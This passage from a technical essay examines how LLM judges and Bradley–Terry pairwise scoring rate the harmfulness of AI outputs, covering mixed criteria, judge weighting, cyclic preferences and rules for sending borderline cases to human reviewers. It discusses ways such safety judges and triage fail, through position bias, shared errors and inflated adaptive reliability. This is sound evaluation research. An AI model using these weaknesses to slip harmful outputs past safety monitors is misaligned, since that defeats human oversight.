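| Y | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0.14 |

X fits between the anchors. Y has no consistent place on this scale, because the judge usually calls it less harmful than an anchor that people passed and more harmful than one they failed. With a threshold at 0, both outputs are borderline, so the evaluator would examine them more closely anyway. With a stricter threshold at −0.3, both score about two standard errors above it and appear to fail with some confidence. That is a fair reading of the verdicts on X, but Y's score is an average of two contradictory results.

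More comparisons with the same anchors won't resolve the contradiction. The evaluator has to look at the residuals, then either find out why the judge treats Y so differently against the two anchors or ask a person to decide.

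## When harm does not reduce to a single score

If a judge's log-odds add up perfectly along every chain of comparisons, the single-score assumption holds: one number per output captures everything the judge's verdicts depend on. But that number may not measure what the safety policy is about, because the judge may blend several criteria that the policy keeps separate.

Suppose somebody asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and the judge's impression of harm is simply the sum of two ratings from 0 to 4:

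| Output | Offensiveness | Practical help | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P insults the neighbour at length but gives no method | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Q politely explains how to pick the lock | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| R is slightly rude and mentions that locks can be picked | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The verdicts contain no persistent cycles, and a Bradley–Terry model fits them exactly. But if the policy allows rudeness and fails any output with a practical help rating of 2 or more, only Q should fail. Q is in the middle of the scale, so every threshold that fails Q also fails P. Human labels can reveal this problem. If P and Q were anchors, P would be above Q on the scale even though people passed P and failed Q. More comparisons or a check of the residuals won't reveal it, because the verdicts do follow one scale.

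### When the criteria outvote each other

A judge that weighs criteria differently can produce a cycle without making a single mistake. Take three outputs, ranked here from most harmful (1st) to least (3rd) on three criteria:

| Output | Specificity | Immediacy | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: exact instructions for damaging a boiler in a block of flats, which would fail months later | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
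| B: a general method for sabotaging a car that someone will drive today | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C: a vague suggestion for causing panic at a concert this weekend | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Suppose the judge picks whichever output is worse on most of the criteria. Output A is worse than B on specificity and people at risk, B is worse than C on specificity and immediacy, and C is worse than A on immediacy and people at risk. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with criteria in place of voters. Repeated verdicts average out cycles caused by noise, but this cycle will recur every time.

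A judge that adds up points can't produce such a cycle, because each output has a single total. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third on each criterion, all three outputs get 6. If specificity counts double, the totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. If immediacy counts double, B comes first, and if the number of people counts double, C does. So the weights decide which output ranks as most harmful. In each case the verdicts fit one order, and a reader can't tell from them that equally defensible weights would have changed it.

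### Two kinds of tie

Pooling verdicts can also hide differences between judges. Suppose one judge has a 90% chance of calling output A more harmful than output B, and another has a 10% chance. If each gives 100 verdicts, A wins about 100 of the 200, and a pooled Bradley–Terry fit gives A and B about the same score. Two judges who find the outputs equally harmful would produce about the same total, scores and standard error, although in the first case neither judge is in much doubt.

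The evaluator can tell the cases apart by keeping a separate tally for each judge. Even with ten verdicts each, results of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 are more than three standard errors from what two undecided judges would produce. One verdict each is not enough, because judges with opposite views will disagree 82% of the time and undecided ones 50% of the time, so a single disagreement could easily come from either pair. The verdicts also need varied wording and both presentation orders, since a judge at temperature 0 can look certain about almost anything.

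The two kinds of tie need different responses. Suppose B is an anchor that people marked as failing. A tie from similarity then suggests that A is about as harmful as B and should probably fail too. A few comparisons with other anchors can confirm this.

When a tie comes from judges disagreeing, more verdicts only make the 50% estimate more precise. The evaluator has to find out why the judges differ. One judge may have misread A, in which case the evaluator can drop its verdicts on that output. Or one judge may look at how offensive an output is and the other at how useful it would be to a criminal. Somebody then has to establish which criterion the policy uses, because statistics can't determine that.

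Pooling can also produce a clear winner that the best-informed judge would reject. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding expert and two generalists compare a terse but correct answer with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, while each generalist prefers it only 15%. The pooled figure is 31%, so the buggy answer wins, and collecting more verdicts makes that result look more certain. A safety panel might make the same mistake about a fluent, polite answer whose danger only a chemist would notice.

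### Ranking court rulings by severity

A recent ranking of legal texts shows how weighted criteria work in practice. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) looked for the most severe passages in the published criminal rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They first selected the 648 paragraphs that had more than 1,000 characters and contained at least one term from a list of obscene, sexual and violent words.

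Three LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Large) then compared pairs of extracts at temperature 0. Each judge received every pair in both orders and abstained if its two verdicts disagreed. Each extract appeared in about 12 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model turned the results into severity scores, and the researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring extracts.

The rankings from the three judges had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.73, which means that two judges put roughly 86% of pairs in the same order. That is good agreement, considering that each extract was compared with only about 12 of the 647 others. It is weaker evidence about the order of extracts close to the cutoff at rank 100. With 12 comparisons, a score has a standard error of at least 0.58, so some of the extracts on either side of the cutoff could probably have changed places.

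The contents of the top 100 are more striking. According to an LLM classifier, 89% were about sexual content or minors and 11% were about physical violence. None belonged to the other categories, which included drugs, insults and discrimination. The word list may account for some of this, as it favoured sexual and violent material from the start. But the judges also had a rubric with five criteria "in order of weight":

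1. how explicitly and graphically the text describes the harm
2. how violent the acts are
3. whether there is sexual content, and how explicit it is
4. how vulnerable the victims are and whether somebody exploits them, with children the main concern
5. how many victims there are and how badly they suffer

An extract about child sexual abuse can rate highly on both the third and the fourth criterion, while the number of victims comes last. The rubric gives the order of the weights but not their size, and the size can matter just as much. Take two imaginary extracts with ratings from 0 to 4:

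| Criterion | Abuse of one child | Attack on a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 3 | 3 |
| Physical violence | 1 | 4 |
| Sexual content | 4 | 0 |
| Vulnerable victims | 4 | 1 |
| Number and severity of victims | 1 | 4 |
| **Total with weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1** | **40** | **37** |
| **Total with weights 16, 8, 4, 2, 1** | **81** | **86** |

Both sets of weights follow the rubric, yet they disagree about which extract is more severe.

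Wuhrmann and colleagues argue that because the judges agree, the severity order is reliable and not an artefact of one model. That seems fair, but all three judges had the same rubric, so their agreement can't show that its weights are right. Repeating the comparisons with the criteria in a different order would show how much of the top 100 depends on their order.

These weights are reasonable for a collection of graphic passages, but they would be a poor basis for a safety policy with separate rules on drugs and hate speech. A threshold at rank 100 would have passed every extract in those two categories, however serious it was under the rule for its category.

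### One score per criterion

The evaluator can instead ask the judge a separate question about each criterion, fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores to the answers, and give each set its own anchors and threshold. An output fails if any of its scores is above the threshold for that criterion. In the burglary example, Q would fail for practical help, and P would pass because the policy sets no limit on rudeness. If the policy needs to trade one criterion off against another, the evaluator can write down the weights rather than leave them to the judge.

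This takes more verdicts, although a judge can answer several questions in one call. Using several thresholds also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an acceptable output has a 5% chance of exceeding each of five thresholds, and the errors are independent, it has a 23% chance of exceeding at least one.

A more serious difficulty is that LLM judges may mix criteria even when the prompt names only one. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this by having four models give texts an absolute label, safe or unsafe, under one criterion at a time. "Appearance" covered offensive wording, "intention" covered the author's harmful aims, and "demonstration" covered usable methods or details. A message asking how to kill a person and get away with it shows harmful intention but contains no usable methods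 or details, yet Llama 3.1 70B labelled it unsafe under both criteria.

On Toxic-Chat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, the four models matched the original overall labels 90% to 94% of the time. But where the correct labels for intention and demonstration differed, the models got both right in only 6% to 17% of cases. Flipping a coin for each label would get both right 25% of the time. A model can do worse by giving the same answer under both criteria, since one answer must then be wrong. On the other three datasets, the models got both labels right in 22% to 53% of such cases.

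The criterion labels came from GPT-4.1, so some of the errors may be in the labels. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority vote of five human annotators matched the labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. The experiment didn't include pairwise verdicts, which could be better or worse at separating criteria. An evaluator could test them the same way by choosing pairs in which one output is more offensive and the other more useful, then checking whether the verdict changes depending on which criterion the judge is asked about.

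Zhang and colleagues' labeling method suggests a possible improvement. Without seeing the three criteria, GPT-4.1 rated each text from 0 to 10 on six narrower factors, including offensive words, procedural steps and neutral reporting, and fixed formulas turned the ratings into labels. For example, a text counted as demonstrating harm if its harmful theme scored above 3 and either its procedural steps or its vivid details scored above 4. Judges could compare outputs on factors like these instead of rating each one. Anyone could still read and dispute the formula, unlike the weights inside a judge.

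### Weighting the judges

Two models from 2026 deal with a simpler difference between judges, which is that some are more discerning than others. They give each judge k a reliability parameter α:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ picks } i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big)$$

If output i is 1 unit more harmful than output j, a judge with an α of 2 picks it 88% of the time and a judge with an α of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. For outputs that are close together, the information in a verdict grows with the square of α, so one verdict from the first judge gives about as much information as 16 from the second. The fit estimates the scores and the reliabilities together, without human labels. The overall scale is again arbitrary, so the software has to fix it, for example by making the α values multiply to 1. With a single judge, changing α only changes the unit of the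 scores.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, used this model to rank chatbots. In their simulations, ordinary Bradley–Terry confidence intervals became less trustworthy as the data grew, because ignoring the differences between judges biased the scores and more data narrowed the intervals around the biased values. With ten LLM judges on Chatbot Arena data, accounting for each judge's reliability raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

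The estimated reliabilities are also plausible. In one pool of eight judges, α was 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The DeepSeek model almost always chose the first answer in Liu and colleagues' data, so it deserves very little weight.

*Who can we trust?* introduces the other model, BT-σ, which has 1/σ in place of the α in the formula above and uses the judges' probabilities instead of their bare verdicts. Eight small open models compared machine-written summaries, and the researchers measured the correlation with human rankings, multiplied by 100. Treating all the judges equally gave 49.4, BT-σ gave 50.5, and the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, gave 50.4. The gain is small, but the method has some value because an evaluator without human labels wouldn't have known to choose Gemma.

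Without human labels, α measures how closely a judge's verdicts follow the fitted scores, which come from the same panel of judges, so it can't show whether the judge is right. In *Who can we trust?*, the estimated reliability correlated at 0.72 with a judge's agreement with people and at 0.90 with its freedom from cycles. A judge can be very consistent and still be wrong, for example if it always penalises an alarming tone.

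Suppose five judges compare many pairs in which one output sounds alarming but is harmless, while the other sounds calm but is dangerous. Three judges react to tone and call the alarming one more harmful 90% of the time. The other two read more carefully and do so only 20% of the time. Pooling all the verdicts gives 62%, which is wrong but not strongly so. In the weighted model, each judge's α must be positive, so no scale can fit both groups. The likelihood is higher when the scale matches the three judges at 90% and the α of the two careful judges is close to zero, so weighting produces the same wrong ranking as pooling, but with more confidence.

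The fit doesn't always follow the majority of judges. If the three judges had picked the alarming output only 60% of the time and the other two had picked the calm one 99% of the time, the fit would have followed the two. The model gives decisive judges more weight whether or not they are correct. *Who can we trust?* acknowledges that unsupervised methods cannot tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator can check each judge against human-labelled anchors before giving it extra weight.

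### Keeping the disagreement visible

A reliability parameter can make a judge's preferences weaker or stronger but can't reverse them, so it has no way to represent the coding expert who disagrees with the generalists. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second part to the log-odds:

$$\alpha_k(\theta_i - \theta_j) + u_k \cdot (v_i - v_j)$$

θ is the panel's consensus score. The vector v describes those features of an item on which the judges disagree, and u describes how much judge k favours those features. The method estimates all three from the verdicts.

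In one simulation, six judges were competent at mathematics and three at coding, and each was close to random outside its own field. The fit used no information about which judge belonged to which group. Over 50 runs, this model recovered the correct ranking 48 times, the reliability-only model 35 times, and ordinary pooling never. But each judge gave 4,800 verdicts on just 12 items, far more than a triage budget would allow.

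On Chatbot Arena data, the model predicted 65% of new verdicts correctly, compared with 58% for both pooling and reliabilities alone. For the pairs of chatbots closest to a tie, it predicted 68% correctly, compared with 57% for pooling and 58% for reliabilities alone. This suggests that a fair share of those near-ties came from judges disagreeing rather than from the chatbots being similar, since verdicts would be hard to predict if every judge were undecided.

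The consensus score is only an average over the panel. In the coding example, the model correctly shows that the expert disagrees, but its consensus ranks the buggy answer first, as pooling does. A large biased source can also heavily distort the consensus. Yu and colleagues added an artificial judge that always favoured certain chatbots and gave about as many verdicts as the whole original panel. On Chatbot Arena, the new consensus had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the old one. The simpler methods did worse, at 0.06 and 0.03.

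*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) goes further and lets each judge have its own view of a value such as kindness. Each language model under evaluation has a list of coordinates, its "disposition", and each judge has a list of weights, its "lens". The judge's score for a model is the sum of the model's coordinates, each multiplied by the matching weight. The same method can be applied to outputs P and Q, whose coordinates for offensiveness and practical help are (4, 0) and (0, 3). A judge with weights of 1 and 0.2 scores P at 4 and Q at 0.6, and calls P more harmful 97% of the time. A judge with those weights swapped scores P at 0.8 and Q at 3, and calls P more harmful 10% of the time.

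Lenses can differ even when the judges share a model and a rubric. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures who judged each other's kindness by the same rubric. The fitted lenses spread along an axis from secular to sacred, with Richard Feynman and Lenin towards the secular end and Pope Francis at the sacred end.

EigenBench then combines the judges' views into one score per model, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves. This assumes that models that follow a value more closely are also better at recognising it in others. Chang and colleagues note that whether this holds probably depends on the value, since plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness. The assumption looks doubtful for harm. A model that refused every request would look extremely safe, so its judgments would get a lot of weight, but it might be terrible at judging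 which detailed answers are acceptable.

In a test of EigenBench, 15 models judged each other's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. Competent models tend to converge on the right answers to science questions, but there is no similar reason to expect them to agree on where a safety policy should draw its line. EigenBench also measures a model's average behaviour over many scenarios, so it doesn't score individual outputs.

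### Models that can represent cycles

In EigenBench, each judge still has one score per item, so no judge's own preferences can form a cycle. The general preference model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), removes this restriction. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the model's mathematics to much older theories of choice. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) also gives competitors several coordinates to capture cycles.

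In its simplest form, the general preference model places each output at an angle a on a circle, like a number on a clock face. The log-odds that output i beats output j are

$$\sin(a_i - a_j)$$

If A is at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, then A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C and, continuing round the circle, C is 120° ahead of A. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so each output beats the next about 70% of the time, as in the perfect cycle of the previous section.

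A circle has no highest position, so an output's place on it gives the evaluator no number to compare with a safety threshold. The evaluator could instead compare the output with one failed anchor, but an anchor elsewhere on the circle might well give the opposite answer.

The circle also has no place for an output worse than all three. To beat A, B and C, it would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each of them, which is impossible because they are spread around the whole circle. Adding dimensions helps in this case. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for an output that beats all its members. This is a problem for a safety evaluation, where the clearly worst output matters most.

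Their solution is a hybrid that adds an ordinary Bradley–Terry score r to the cyclic part:

$$\text{log-odds} = (r_i - r_j) + \text{cyclic part}$$

A sufficiently high r can now put an output above any cycle. On artificial data with a cycle of three answers and a fourth that beat them all, the hybrid learned the pattern faster than a four-dimensional general preference model and ended up more accurate, while the two-dimensional one failed to learn the cycle. The gains on a standard test, RewardBench 2, were much smaller. The table shows percentage scores with two base language models, using the better of two sizes of the general preference model and the hybrid by overall score:

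| | Gemma 2B, all | Gemma 2B, safety | Llama 3.1 8B, all | Llama 3.1 8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9 | 80.7 | 70.1 | 92.7 |
| General preference model | 56.4 | 81.1 | 70.1 | 92.2 |
| Hybrid | 57.6 | 82.0 | 71.0 | 92.9 |

The safety part of the test has 450 prompts, so with Llama the hybrid's lead over Bradley–Terry is a single prompt. Huang and colleagues also emphasize the hybrid's result on questions with several equally correct answers, 74.5% against 73.5%. That part has 102 questions, so the difference is again one question. If persistent cycles are rare in ordinary preference data, large gains were unlikely.

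A safety threshold on r alone ignores the cyclic part, which may hold some of the information about the overall order. In theory, r contains all of that information only if the cyclic coordinates average zero. In one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, and Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking. Even with a perfect separation, A, B and C would all have the same r, so the threshold would treat them the same way as a three-way tie.

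## Choosing which cases go to human reviewers

Whichever model produces the scores, the evaluator has a harm score for each output, a safety threshold, and some uncertainty about both. Human reviewers can't read every output, so the evaluator should send them the ones where their review is most likely to change the decision.

### The basic rule

Let θ be an output's harm score and τ the threshold. If the errors in the two numbers are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

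$$SE(\theta - \tau) = \sqrt{SE(\theta)^2 + SE(\tau)^2}$$

The output passes if the 95% interval for θ − τ is entirely below zero and fails if the interval is entirely above zero. If the interval includes zero, a human reviewer checks the output.

Suppose an output scores 0.5, the threshold is 0.1, and each has a standard error of 0.3. The gap is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.42, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.43 to 1.23. Because the interval includes zero, the output goes to review even though its score is above the threshold. With the same standard errors, it would need a score above 0.93 to fail automatically.

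An error in an output's score θ affects only that output, while an error in the threshold τ shifts every decision in the same direction. Running more comparisons on an output reduces only the error in θ. If the threshold's standard error stays at 0.3, any output within 0.59 of the threshold goes to review even after a million comparisons. Labelling more anchors near the threshold may then be a better use of money than calling the judge again.

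Some outputs should go to a human reviewer regardless of their interval. These include outputs with large residuals against particular anchors, and outputs that score in the middle because the judges firmly disagree.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The 95% rule treats both kinds of mistake alike, which is rarely right for safety. Let q be the chance that an output is really above the threshold. In the example, the gap is 0.94 standard errors above zero, so q is about 83% if the errors are normally distributed and the evaluator knew nothing about the output beforehand.

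Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of λ, and a human review has a loss of r, and assume that the reviewer gets the answer right. If q is the probability that the output is unsafe, the expected loss is λq for passing it, 1 − q for failing it, and r for reviewing it. When r/λ is less than 1 − r, the best rule is to pass the output if q is below r/λ, fail it if q is above 1 − r, and send it to a reviewer if q is in between.

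| Cost of a miss | Cost of a review | Pass if q is below | Fail if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2% | 80% |

The top row is the 95% rule, so that rule is the best choice if a miss is no worse than a false alarm and a review is one-fortieth as bad as either. These are odd assumptions to adopt by default.

Making a miss ten times as bad moves only the boundary for passing. With a review cost of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.42, an output now has to be 0.99 below the threshold to pass, compared with 0.54 when the two mistakes were equally bad. The boundary for failing stays at 0.54 above the threshold. The example output goes to review under the first three rows and fails under the last, where the review cost is so high that an 83% chance of harm is enough to fail it without review.

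### When harmful outputs are rare

The evaluator usually knows beforehand that most outputs are harmless. Suppose harm scores in ordinary traffic are normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Then only 1.8% of outputs are above a threshold of 0.1. Some of the outputs that appear to be above it are milder ones whose scores were estimated too high, and this happens often because mild outputs are so much more common.

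Bayes' rule combines the measured score with this distribution. For a measured score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3, the chance of harm becomes:

| Standard error of the score | Ignoring the traffic | Allowing for the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 72% | 33% |

The correction is much larger for the less precise score. It resembles the regularisation that pulls rarely compared outputs towards the middle, but here the evaluator measures the middle on a random sample of real outputs instead of leaving it to a software default. (The anchors won't do for this, since they usually contain far too many violations.)

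Rarity doesn't justify passing either output without review. If the loss is 10 for a missed harmful output and 0.1 for a review, only outputs with less than a 1% chance of harm should pass, and 33% is far above that threshold.

### What the comparisons cost

Comparing an output with anchors of equal harm and known scores gives the smallest standard error for a given number of verdicts. Each verdict is then a coin toss under the Bradley–Terry model, and after n independent comparisons

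$$SE(\theta) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Twenty-five comparisons give a standard error of 0.4, and 100 give 0.2. If the threshold were known exactly, the evaluator would need about 96 comparisons to remove the example output, which has a gap of 0.4, from review. A gap of 0.1 would take more than 1,500.

LLM comparisons can be cheap. Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, paid about $120 for 20,000 comparisons of conference papers with GPT-5-mini, or 0.6 cents each. At that price, 100 comparisons for each of 1,000 outputs would cost $600. Most outputs are shorter than a conference paper, so comparing them should cost less, though a stronger judge would cost more.

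Unfortunately, 100 calls are rarely 100 independent comparisons. If the evaluator makes m calls for each pair and the errors in those calls have a correlation of ρ, then N calls are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If each pair gets 10 calls and calls on the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, the number of calls must be divided by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so 100 calls give about as much information as 18 independent ones. This raises the standard error from 0.2, the value for 100 independent calls, to 0.47.

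A correlation of 0.5 between repeated judgments is at the low end of the range measured in one study. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models about whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each item ten times at a temperature of 0.7. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten calls were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With a correlation of ρ, even unlimited repeated calls are equivalent to only 1/ρ independent ones, which is at most two in that range. These were absolute verdicts, and the correlation for pairwise verdicts about harm could be different.

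Spreading the calls over many anchors helps, but every comparison still includes the same output, and a judge that misreads it will carry the mistake from anchor to anchor. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), written for human annotators, shows how little correlation it takes to do damage. To get the equivalent of n₀ independent verdicts, one needs

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1 - n_0\rho}$$

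Getting the equivalent of 25 independent verdicts takes 49 calls if the correlation is 0.02 and 97 if it is 0.03. At 0.04 the denominator is zero, so no number of calls is enough.

Using different judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families made so many of the same mistakes that they amounted to about two independent votes, and the panel didn't meaningfully outperform its best member. *RoPoLL* (2026) derives a similar ceiling of 1.4 to 2 effective judges from average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges. Those correlations appear to be between the judges' scores rather than their errors, so they may partly reflect judges agreeing because they are right.

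### A trial on conference papers

The closest precedent for Bradley–Terry triage is a project by Epstein and colleagues, who wanted to give papers near the acceptance boundary an extra human reviewer and to choose those papers before anybody had read them. They took 1,000 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, ran 40 rounds of random pairings and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. The borderline band was the 30% of papers around the acceptance boundary in the resulting ranking.

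Of the papers in that band, 41% were among the 30% closest to the boundary according to the real decisions and review scores. Picking papers at random would have given 30%. Epstein and colleagues estimate that a conference with 30,000 submissions and 9,000 spare reviews would correct about 24 more decisions by assigning the reviews this way than at random.

That gain is small, and more comparisons would probably not have increased it much, judging by how well the ranking separated accepted from rejected papers. The chance that a random accepted paper ranked above a random rejected one was 0.652 after 5 rounds, 0.686 after 10 and 0.708 after 40. Going from 10 rounds to 40 would have helped more if independent noise had been the main problem.

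Conference decisions are noisy near the boundary, so no method could have matched them closely. Safety reviewers with a written policy may agree with each other more, though the crowdworkers in Safe RLHF suggest otherwise. The project also chose papers only by how close they were to the boundary. A triage rule that used uncertainty intervals would have included papers further away if their scores were poorly measured.

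### Adaptive pairing

Random pairing wastes comparisons on pairs whose verdicts are easy to predict. The information in a verdict is P(1−P), where P is the probability that the judge rates the first output as more harmful. This is 0.25 for two equally harmful outputs, 0.10 for outputs 2 units apart and 0.02 for outputs 4 units apart. Adaptive pairing uses the verdicts so far to choose the next pair, usually two outputs that seem close in harm. For triage, it would compare each output mostly with anchors of similar harm, and stop early on outputs that are clearly far from the threshold.

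Simulations support choosing the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, if errors in the verdicts are random. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) found that this strategy recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise. In a moderately noisy setting, replacing 30% of the verdicts with random choices made little difference.

Xu and colleagues, who fitted the order terms for 15 judges, tested a rule for choosing comparisons that targets the cutoff between the best five answers and the other 25. It beat comparing all pairs equally often. It also beat standard adaptive methods when the judge's verdict on each ordered pair was fixed in advance, but that advantage disappeared when verdicts could vary between calls. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts. Targeting the cutoff seems to matter more than the exact rule for doing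 so.

Close pairs are informative only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, and the model is most likely to fail on them. On these pairs, an LLM judge's position bias is strongest, its verdicts flip most often, and an apology or a confident tone can most easily decide the outcome. People also find close pairs difficult. *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays* (Whitehouse, 2013) describes an adaptive exercise in which 23 teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons of 564 essays. Some of their notes read "Too difficult to decide!", and one judge tossed a coin, as the instructions allowed.

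If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, adaptive pairing also changes the result. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that an ordinary fit then gives more influence to the pairs compared most often. An adaptive scheme would therefore give the most influence to the least trustworthy verdicts.

### Why adaptive results look too reliable

Exam researchers discovered a further problem involving reliability, their estimate of the share of variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences instead of error. The geography exercise had a reported reliability of 0.97, higher than ordinary marking achieves.

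Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from completely random verdicts. Suppose a judge decides every comparison by tossing a coin. Some outputs will win their first few comparisons by luck. Random pairing would then match them with opponents of all scores, and their lead would shrink. Adaptive pairing matches them with other lucky outputs, so their scores stay high even if they win only half of these later comparisons. The lucky and unlucky outputs rarely meet again, although those comparisons would expose the mistake. The scores spread out, which raises the calculated reliability even though the spread is due to chance.

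Bramley and Vitello then measured the inflation on real English essays. They ran an adaptive and a non-adaptive exercise, and also compared every essay in a subset with every other one as a check:

| | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Adaptive, as reported | 0.97 |
| Adaptive, after correction | 0.84 |
| Non-adaptive | 0.72 |

The share of variation due to error was therefore about 16%, not 3%. Adaptive pairing was still more reliable than non-adaptive pairing after the correction, but its scores correlated slightly less with other measures of the students' work, so the extra reliability didn't make the scores more valid.

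The geography scores also look too spread out. They run from −13.1 to 10.8, which implies odds of more than 20 billion to one that the highest-scoring essay would beat the lowest-scoring one, even though each essay had only about 12 comparisons.

According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), these concerns led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and how the original developers changed their algorithm in response.

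A stretched scale moves outputs away from the threshold, so their intervals appear to exclude it and too few cases go to review. A cautious design would start with random comparisons against anchors from the whole range, for the same reasons that "pinpointing" failed in the Ofqual pilots, and add adaptive comparisons only for outputs that are still undecided. It would also hold out a random set of pairs from the fit to check whether the predicted win rates are too extreme.

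If an evaluator checks the interval after every batch and stops as soon as it excludes zero, random variation is more likely to produce a decision. For an output exactly at the threshold, five equally spaced checks raise the probability of leaving review from 5% to about 14%. To correct for this, the evaluator can fix the number of checks in advance and use a wider interval at each one.

### Conformal prediction

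All the intervals so far assume that the Bradley–Terry model and its standard errors are roughly right. Conformal prediction drops this assumption and bases the margin of error on past errors on labelled cases. With 99 labelled cases and a target of 90%, the evaluator sorts the 99 errors by size and uses the 90th smallest as the margin for a new case. The interval then contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model produces a wide interval. Gupta and Kumar's prediction sets for summary ratings are one example of conformal prediction.

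As with those sets, the guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the labelled ones, a condition called exchangeability. It also holds only on average over all cases, so the intervals could be right 99% of the time for recipes and 60% for chemistry.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, applied the method to Elo scores of whole models. They wanted to use only an LLM judge to predict the rating a chatbot would get from human voters. Ordinary Elo scores from the judges' verdicts put the models in nearly the right order, but were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Kargi and Salinas traced this to counting narrow wins the same as decisive ones. They converted the difference between the judge's ratings of two answers into a probability, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to those probabilities instead of the verdicts. Across eight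 judges and 55 models, the average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, or about a tenth of a Bradley–Terry unit.

The conformal margin for the intervals came from 27 models with known human ratings, with each model's error divided by its standard error. On the other 28 models, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge, against a target of 90%. The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, compared with 132 to 261 for ordinary verdicts.

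This is a good result for leaderboards, but the method needs human ratings for calibration. A single answer has no human Elo score, only a few pass-or-fail labels at most.

### Conformal limits on wrong verdicts

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a method closer to triage. It keeps a pairwise verdict only if the judge's confidence is above a cutoff, which is set so that at most a given share of the kept verdicts are wrong. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities, so a preference that depends on position lowers the confidence.

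With an error target of 10%, the calibration adds 0.1 for each correct verdict on a labelled pair and subtracts 0.9 for each wrong one. The method accepts as many verdicts as it can while keeping the total at 1 or more.

SCOPE met the 10% target on a sample of preference data from Safe RLHF's developers, but kept only 14% of the verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B and 20% of those from Qwen2.5-14B. The remaining 80% or more would have had to go to a person or a better judge. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, it kept 59% and 89% of the same judges' verdicts. Both judges are small, older models, and the published prompt is for choosing the better answer. It lists helpfulness among the criteria but doesn't mention harm. SCOPE might have kept more verdicts if the judges had been asked about harm directly.

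Badshah and colleagues also report that a cutoff chosen on RewardBench produced error rates as high as 20% on harder datasets, twice the target. Calibrating a triage rule on typical outputs and applying it to borderline ones is the same mistake, because the labelled cases are easier than the new ones.

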